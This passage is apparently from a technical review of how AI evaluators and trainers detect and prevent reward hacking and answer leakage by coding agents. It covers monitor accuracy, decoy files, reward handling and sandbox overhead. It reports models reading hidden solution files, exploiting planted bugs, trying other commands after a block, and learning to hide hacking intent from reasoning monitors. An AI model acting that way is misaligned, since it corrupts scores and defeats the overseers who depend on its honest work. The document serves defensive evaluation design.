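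Twelve hacks are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 2 misses, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 2 to 48 percent. The researchers read few of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably not be among the 12. They expect larger software projects to be harder to judge than contest problems, which seems right.

For agents on longer tasks, the best evidence is MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Human reviewers read 2,690 of them, and METR tested its monitors only on these. The monitors are language models prompted to classify runs, and they looked for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the runs with these behaviours.

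Whether that is good enough depends on how common violations are. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs and a monitor that catches 85 percent of violations at the same false-alarm rate.

| Runs with a violation | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,600 (16%) | 1,360 | 420 | 76% |

When violations are rare, most alarms are false, so someone has to read the flagged runs before acting on them. Alarms are more reliable when violations are common, but in this example 240 violations still go undetected.

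The monitors may do worse on new kinds of cheating. MALT has only 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking, which METR found through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. Hacks that are hard to find in these ways are probably under-represented. METR warns that doing well on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

### Decoy files

Decoy files, like the planted solutions in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, let a program detect access without a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used this method in text games such as Wordle. They gave each agent a simulated file system with the solution hidden in a file, and counted any read of that file as a hack.

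The rates varied widely among the 12 models. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution in 56 percent of its sessions, and GPT-5.4 never did. But when a game's code contained a planted bug, GPT-5.4 exploited it in 28 percent of sessions. A model that ignores one decoy may still take another shortcut, so an evaluator needs several kinds of decoy.

In a separate experiment with five models, the hack rate generally rose with the difficulty of the game. Telling the agents to follow the rules lowered the rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, though not to zero. When an agent played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it often took several games to find the solution file, but once it had read the file, it almost always read it again in later games. This is a reason to start every episode with a fresh context as well as a fresh workspace.

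The decoy in these games contained the real answer, which is fine for studying behaviour but would corrupt a score. For the credit-risk task, the designer could instead plant a file of 2,000 random labels, half "repaid" and half "default". A classifier built without the file would match about 50 percent of them, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. One that had learned from the file would match far more and would do badly on the real labels. The designer could therefore detect use of the file even if the log did not record the read.

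An honest agent that opens every table in a folder will open the decoy too, so reading it shows at most an attempt to cheat. A close match between the agent's predictions and the decoy's false labels shows that the agent used them. The designer should keep the decoy out of any folder that the starter code loads automatically.

### What to do about an attempt

When a barrier stops an attempt, the simplest response is to return an error and let the agent continue. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on training a coding model, describes checks that intercept forbidden commands before they run. The agent gets an explicit message and carries on without the access. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to download the fix for a video decoder, then looked for later commits. Both attempts failed, and it then worked out a repair by itself, which would have been lost if the run had ended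 at the first attempt.

The drawback of blocking an action is that the agent may look for a way around the block. MIRI notes that after the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands. The IQuest-Q1 developers base their blocking rules on the cases they observe, so they have to keep adding rules.

If an attempt succeeds, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run. Voiding it can inflate the score of an agent that cheats mainly on hard tasks, as the experiments above suggest agents do. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 easy tasks out of 100. Of the 40 hard ones, it fails 20 and passes 20 by finding the answers. Its raw score is 80 percent. Voiding the 20 leaked runs gives 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, while scoring them as zero gives 60 percent. That may be too low, because the agent might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly. Rerunning them with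 the leak closed would show how many.

PostTrainBench penalizes a contaminated run by giving it the base model's score, which doesn't punish an agent that was going to fail anyway. Suppose a developer used the benchmark for training, with a base score of 7.5 and a score of 50 for a contaminated model. If an honest run would score 23, contamination raises the expected score unless the judge catches more than about 64 percent of cases, from (50 − 23)/(50 − 7.5). If an honest run would score only 10, the judge has to catch more than 94 percent, so harder tasks require a more reliable judge.

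In reinforcement learning, the response also determines what the agent learns. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the formula that Xiaomi's developers start from, which weights each run by its reward minus its group's average reward. For example, eight attempts at a task might include one leaked pass, one honest pass and six failures.

| Response to the leaked pass | Weight of the leaked pass | Weight of the honest pass | Weight of each failure |
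|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.750 | +0.750 | −0.250 |
| Drop it from the training data | None | +0.857 | −0.143 |
| Set its reward to zero | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |

Dropping the run stops training from rewarding the leak, and giving it a reward of zero discourages the leak about as much as it discourages an ordinary failure. But if the leaked run was the only one that passed, a reward of zero makes all eight rewards zero. Every run's weight is then zero too, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Discouraging leaks on such tasks requires a negative reward.

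Detector errors are a reason to drop flagged runs rather than give them a reward of zero. If the detector wrongly flags an honest pass, dropping the run only wastes it, but a reward of zero teaches the agent to avoid a good solution. A sensible compromise is to give zero only to confirmed violations and to drop or review doubtful cases. *IQuest-Q1* excludes confirmed cases from training and can send suspicious ones for further review. It also mentions penalties for reward hacking during reinforcement learning but does not give their size.

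The MiMo-V2.6 developers set the reward to zero when their grader confirms that a run depended on a leaked answer. To remove opportunities for such hacks beforehand, they have a separate agent attack each prepared environment and fix what it finds, repeating this until it finds nothing more. They also trained the model on examples of its own earlier hacks, rewritten so that it notices the faulty reasoning and returns to the task. The share of runs with a confirmed hack stayed below 2 percent throughout training. With about 25,000 runs per training step, there could still be nearly 500 confirmed hacks in a step, plus any that the grader missed.

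Blocked attempts also need to be handled during training, because in MiMo-V2.6 a run's weight normally applies to everything the agent wrote in it. If an agent tries to download the fix, gets an error and then solves the task honestly, training reinforces the failed download along with the solution. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a method for handling malformed commands, in which the developers remove the faulty passage from the update when the run passed and penalise it more heavily when the run failed. The same method should work for blocked attempts, since the log shows where they occurred.

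Penalties can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to hack. With enough optimisation pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and kept hacking. They advise developers against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning.

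For most leaks, a developer can base the penalty on the agent's actions rather than its reasoning. METR found that monitors detected reward hacking about as well without the reasoning as with it, probably because the hack shows up in the code. The audits in *IQuest-Q1* examine commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions. Recall from training is harder to penalise this way, because the judges used by Ludwig and colleagues had to read the agent's reasoning to recognise it. Penalising recall would therefore also penalise the reasoning that reveals it.

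## What enforcement costs in running time

Enforcement can lengthen an episode at four points: when an isolated workspace starts, whenever something checks a file access, when a trusted grader computes a score, and when a barrier refuses an honest action and the agent has to try something else. Adding these delays to the time without enforcement gives

T = B + S + n·c + g·G + k·R.

The last column of the table is an invented example, not a measurement.

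| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total time of the episode | To be calculated |
| B | Baseline, the time without enforcement | 600 seconds |
| S | Start-up time that enforcement adds | 10 seconds |
| n | Number of checked file accesses | 50,000 |
| c | Time per check | 20 microseconds |
| g | Number of trusted gradings | 1 or 3 |
| G | Time per trusted grading | 60 seconds |
| k | Number of refused honest actions | 0 |
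| R | Average time lost per refusal | Not needed, since k is 0 |

With one grading, enforcement adds 10 + 1 + 60 = 71 seconds, an overhead of about 12 percent. With three gradings it adds 191 seconds, or 32 percent. All 50,000 file checks together take one second, so making them faster would hardly change the total.

The example has no refusals, but a single refusal could add more running time than all the other overhead combined. If a permission error stops the training program after 200 seconds and the agent needs 40 more seconds to correct its code, the overhead with one grading rises from 12 to 52 percent.

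Locking the grader slowed natural agents by 25 to 31 percent but the no-op agent by only about 2 percent. Atinafu and Cohen suggest this is because natural agents trigger more evaluations, each with its own trusted computation. If one grading accounts for the 2 percent and the baselines were equal, the natural agents would have needed 12 to 16 gradings per episode to slow down that much. Counting the gradings in each episode would test this explanation.

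### When file checks matter

At 20 microseconds per check, checking three million file accesses takes as long as one 60-second grading. The next table varies the number of accesses and the baseline. It assumes one grading and keeps the other invented values.

| File accesses | 10-minute baseline | 1-hour baseline | 10-hour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 million | 28% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
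| 50 million | 178% | 30% | 3.0% |

Steps that happen only once per episode, such as start-up or final grading, take up little of a long GPU run. File checks may still take up a noticeable share, because a longer run may open more files. Suppose a training set has a million images in separate files, and the program opens each one 90 times. The checks then take 1,800 seconds, or 5 percent of a ten-hour run. If eight loading processes share the work, each spends 225 seconds on checks, and the run takes no longer as long as they load data faster than the GPU uses it.

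Packing the images into a few large files would remove nearly all of these checks, because the program would open far fewer files. In the credit-risk task, the loans are already in a handful of tables, and most file accesses come from Python loading its libraries. Start-up time matters more in this task. A classifier that trains in ten seconds would take twice as long with the ten-second start-up in the example.

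### Filters, supervisors and tracers

The hypothetical 20 microseconds is near the slow end of what real mechanisms take. *SysComb* (2026) timed a million calls that only ask the kernel for a process's ID, on a server with a Threadripper 2950X processor running Linux 6.8.

| Mechanism | Time per call | Extra time for 50,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 microseconds | None |
| System-call filter | 0.22 microseconds | 0.003 seconds |
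| Filter that refers calls to a supervisor | 5.2 microseconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Tracer | 12 microseconds | 0.6 seconds |

A filter is faster than a supervisor or tracer because it runs inside the kernel, so the computer doesn't have to switch to another process and back. But protecting particular files requires a supervisor, a tracer or a system such as Landlock. A supervisor that reads the path and opens the file itself will take longer than 5.2 microseconds.

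Tracing adds a long delay if the tracer stops the program at every system call instead of only when it opens a file. A program that makes 50 million system calls would lose about ten minutes on this server. The delay varies between machines, and *ASC-Hook* (2024) reports only 2.1 microseconds per traced call on an Arm processor. That test returned a made-up value instead of carrying out the call, which makes tracing look somewhat faster than it is.

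*eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a monitor that intercepts calls in the kernel and can block them based on their arguments. On average, the monitor took 23 microseconds to reach a decision and slowed test programs by less than 2.5 percent. The tests included both compute-heavy and I/O-heavy programs.

A filter adds a small delay to each system call, which can add up in a program that makes many of them. *SysComb* includes tests of nine server programs that measured the time within which 90 percent of requests were answered. The filter raised this time by 0.1 percent for the web server Nginx and by 10 percent for Lighttpd, another web server. The slowdown for a training program that spends most of its time on calculations should be closer to Nginx's. In *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), filtering changed the results of a set of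 operating-system benchmarks by less than they varied between runs.

Monitoring file access takes time even when it blocks nothing. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) reports that intercepting file calls inside a virtual machine changed read and write speeds by about 4 percent. The method it proposes monitors only selected files from outside the machine, and its effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. That suits held-out data well, since the designer usually wants to monitor a few files, not every library that Python loads.

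### Landlock, SELinux and gVisor

In *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran ten steps of a rotating-star simulation with and without Landlock. Both runs took about 92 seconds. This is good evidence that Landlock adds little running time to programs that mostly calculate, but the result may not apply to a program that opens millions of small files.

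In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) combined Landlock with a system-call filter and a supervisor for cases that fixed rules can't handle. They tested it on Linux 6.18 with a six-core Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. The sandbox added about five milliseconds to a program's startup time. Redis, an in-memory database, handled as many requests inside the sandbox as outside, within measurement noise.

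The Redis test used fixed rules, so the kernel could apply them without calling the supervisor on each request. When the supervisor handled every network message, a round trip between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. With one message in each direction, the supervisor added about 17 microseconds per message, close to the invented figure. Supervised file access may add a similar delay, though Wang and Zheng didn't time it separately.

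The SELinux figures are older and come from *Analyzing the Overhead of Filesystem Protection Using Linux Security Modules*, for which Zhang, Jaeger and Liu (2021) tested Linux 5.3 on a two-core Intel i7-6500U with a solid-state disk. Opening a file took 87 percent longer with SELinux's checks, but that is only about one microsecond, or one second per million files. Reading an open file took 13 percent longer. They had turned off policy enforcement, so looking up the rules would add to these times. The checks on opening a file also took longer when its path passed through more directories.

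gVisor has a larger effect because it handles system calls in a kernel of its own. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor made sequential file reads 20 to 40 percent slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The paper considers this acceptable because the agents wait 0.5 to 3 seconds for each reply from their language model. A training program may have no such waits and may read data throughout. If reading takes a tenth of the run and nothing overlaps it, gVisor would add 2 to 4 percent.

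### Starting a sandbox

Published start-up times differ widely, even for the same software.

| Software | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 0.006 seconds | Not included |
| Docker container | About 0.3 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| gVisor | About 0.2 seconds | 0.68 seconds |
| Kata Containers virtual machine | Not included | 1.9 seconds |
| Firecracker virtual machine | About 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

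The two sources may have measured Firecracker's start time between different points. Booting a small kernel takes less time than preparing a container in which the agent can run commands. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. For containers that hold agents' tools, *AgentBound* (2025) reports 150 to 300 milliseconds on macOS and up to 400 on Debian. The slowest start in the table would add only 0.4 percent to a ten-minute episode.

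*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that start-up time matters more when episodes are short. Start-up also takes longer in large training runs, mainly because each task needs its own disk image. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates sandboxes for Amazon's agent training. The service made 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, on machines with 96 virtual processors each. With software-repair images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, the median creation time was 4.1 seconds if the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds if it had to download it.

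DeepSeek avoids downloading most of each container image by fetching parts only when a program reads them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines, each with 192 hardware threads and 512 GB of memory. The workload finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as with images already on the machines. It took over an hour when the machines downloaded complete images first. In another test, the time fell from 79 minutes to 45 when sandboxes mounted a shared read-only copy of the workspace files instead of each unpacking its own. Giving every episode a fresh workspace can therefore add little running time, but only if the designer sets up the storage for it.

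Network restrictions also increase startup time. In single tests at Amazon, the median creation time rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds when the service installed rules for both incoming and outgoing traffic.

Stronger isolation may increase memory use more than running time. One of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 small virtual machines. A training job that runs 32,000 sandboxes at once would fill ten machines if it used containers, or 40 if it used virtual machines.

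The formula leaves out the delay per command, which arises when the agent's software runs outside the workspace and sends its commands in. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a command that did nothing took a median of 2.0 milliseconds with Amazon's service and 203.5 milliseconds with OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative. They caution that their OpenSandbox set-up may not have been optimal. *Orchard* (2026) reports 0.28 seconds per command in a test with 1,000 sandboxes. At these rates, an episode with 200 commands would spend between 0.4 seconds and nearly a minute on this delay.

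### Obtaining a clean grading environment

The invented figure of 60 seconds applies when trusted grading is done in addition to grading in the workspace. If the separate grader replaces the one in the workspace, the only added time is for setting up a clean environment and copying the outputs into it. Amazon works this way, and obtaining a grading sandbox took a median of 6.2 seconds. Using 6.2 seconds instead of 60 reduces the overhead in the example from 12 percent to about 3 percent.

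Yan and colleagues also found that the learner, the program that updates the model, spent 4.5 to 6.8 percent of its time waiting for fresh grading sandboxes. It has to wait because it can't use an attempt until it has been graded. Running the tests took another 8 to 11 percent with one test suite and 38 percent with two, but the tests would have to run even without separation. Waits for the agents' own sandboxes took at most 0.9 percent.

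These shares don't translate directly into a slower training run, because other attempts continue in the meantime. Amazon tried preparing grading sandboxes in advance, which cut the median wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds. Over three pairs of training runs, steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. The idle sandboxes also multiplied reserved processor time by 2.46. Amazon now creates grading sandboxes on demand by default, which seems right on this evidence.

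Reusing a grading sandbox means starting fewer new ones, but it weakens the separation between attempts, since code from one may leave something behind for the next. Yan and colleagues tested reuse with a check for changes to the project, installed packages, running processes and other recorded settings. The check took a median of 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. It required a new sandbox only 8 times in 64,199 on SWE-bench Verified, but 23.7 percent of the time on another set of repair tasks. It can't detect changes to anything it doesn't record.

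In three of Amazon's training campaigns, all the sandboxes together cost an estimated 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs, so developers have little financial reason to skip the separate grading sandbox.

### Typical delays and the slowest ones

A training step that waits for a group of attempts lasts as long as the slowest of them, so the median can be misleading. Amazon's trainer usually needs 32 attempts per step. If it had to wait for 32 particular attempts, there would be a 28 percent chance (1 − 0.99³²) that at least one was among the slowest 1 percent.

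The slowest sandbox starts often have little to do with isolation. Yan and colleagues created 1,000 sandboxes with the default placement and another 1,000 spread evenly across machines. The default placement put up to 65 new sandboxes on one machine, and assigning their network addresses caused delays.

| Delay | Default placement | Spread across machines |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, including the queue | 61.8 seconds | 56.2 seconds |
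| Creation time exceeded by 1 percent of sandboxes | 57 seconds | 8 seconds |

The medians are similar because the service is set to limit how fast it creates sandboxes, and about 50 seconds of each median was spent waiting in the resulting queue. The batches ran one after the other, so other traffic on the cluster could account for part of the difference.

Asynchronous training, which Amazon uses, reduces the time lost to slow starts. The learner updates the model with whichever groups are complete, though a delayed attempt still takes up a slot that another attempt could use. An evaluator who needs a score for every task can't avoid the wait this way. When Yan and colleagues checked 280 tasks with a 120-second limit for start-up and image download, nine ended without a result.

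Slow cases matter much less for individual file checks. *eBPF-PATROL* reports an average delay of 23 microseconds per decision, with 1 percent of decisions taking longer than 41 microseconds. A program triggers thousands of these checks, so the total delay depends mostly on the average.

### Refusals of honest actions

We can learn little from published overheads about k, the number of honest actions a barrier refuses, or R, the time lost to each refusal. Agents completed almost the same share of tasks in Thaman's hardened environment as in the unhardened one, but they may have taken longer.

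If a test needs the network, a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic can cause an agent to receive a reward of zero for a correct solution. Yan and colleagues at Amazon graded the 500 reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified under several conditions. The verdict changed with the conditions for 15 of them, including 11 when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Before training, Amazon now tests each task under the restrictions that will apply during training, checking that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so 500 tasks would need 30 to 70 sandbox-hours. The check runs once per configuration, not in every episode. It doesn't cover every legitimate approach, since an agent may need a file or connection that the reference solution doesn't use.

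### The running cost of judges

A judge that reads short records takes little time. *MCAIR* (2026) reports an average of one to three seconds per call, and a three-second call would add 0.5 percent to a ten-minute episode. In the same paper, giving the judge the full record of an episode instead of only the final answer raised the text it processed from about 1,160 tokens to about 5,000. Coding agents can produce far longer records, so reviewing them will often take longer.

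The delay depends mainly on whether any step has to wait for the result of a check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that ran in parallel with training and so didn't lengthen it. The detector investigated records in several rounds, using an average of 1.67 million tokens and costing about $0.046 per training run. That price depends heavily on the model and provider.

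*AgentTune* (2026) advises against calling a judge for every attempt inside the training loop because doing so adds a long delay for little gain in useful feedback. It recommends judges for evaluation reports instead. The objection is weaker when a judge looks for leaks, since training can reinforce them. But the verdict then has to arrive before the update, while the developer can still drop the attempt. A program can reduce the delay by searching the logs first and sending only suspicious attempts to the judge.

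Having people review alarms can cost more than running the judge. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs and a violation rate of 1 percent, the monitor raised 580 alarms. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 97 hours.

### Engineering effort

A barrier that adds nothing to running time can still take weeks to set up. Brandt and colleagues confined one large physics program by adding a single line of code, once they had found the right place for it. But on one version of Linux, Landlock blocked an honest test program from using shared memory, while a similar test worked on another version. Brandt and colleagues also could not confine the part of their service that submits jobs to the cluster in the time they had, because the job scheduler needed so many permissions.

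Compatibility can also determine a developer's choice of isolation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers started with gVisor alone and later moved some sandboxes to small virtual machines, which behave more like ordinary Linux. Amazon kept ordinary containers, partly because gVisor supports only some features of the packet filter that blocks outgoing traffic. Its containers therefore share a kernel with other jobs, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that this setup would stop a malicious program.

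Running such a service takes continuing work. Yan and colleagues record 41 operational problems, including some that defeated the barriers. In one check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because the software didn't install the rule blocking it. In an earlier version, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes, and could have changed the reward if it had reached a grading sandbox. Measuring running time would not reveal either fault.

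### The options compared

| Option | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | Leakage and grader tampering | No added time, but scores that may be worthless |
| In-process denial | Direct reads of listed files by the training program | Reads through other programs or compiled code, unlisted copies, grader tampering | Single-digit percentages for Atinafu and Cohen's natural agents. Time lost to refusals: no measurement found |
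| Operating-system denial | Reads of protected files by any program in the workspace | Unlisted copies, data read before the block began, attacks on the kernel | About 5 milliseconds per start in Wang and Zheng's tests. Training that opens millions of files: no measurement found |
| Removal of copies | Reads of whatever the designer deleted | Missed copies, public copies if the network is open, the model's own memory | Preparation before the episode. Effect on episode length: no measurement found |
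| Separate grading | Changes to the grader, and reads of files that only the grader has | Copies elsewhere, outputs that exploit a weak grader, fitting to repeated scores | 4.5–6.8% of the learner's time spent waiting for fresh sandboxes, according to Yan and colleagues |
| Rules with judges | Some attempts, if the agent follows the rules | Any violation that the judge misses | 1–3 seconds per call on short records in *MCAIR*. People's time to check alarms: no measurement found |
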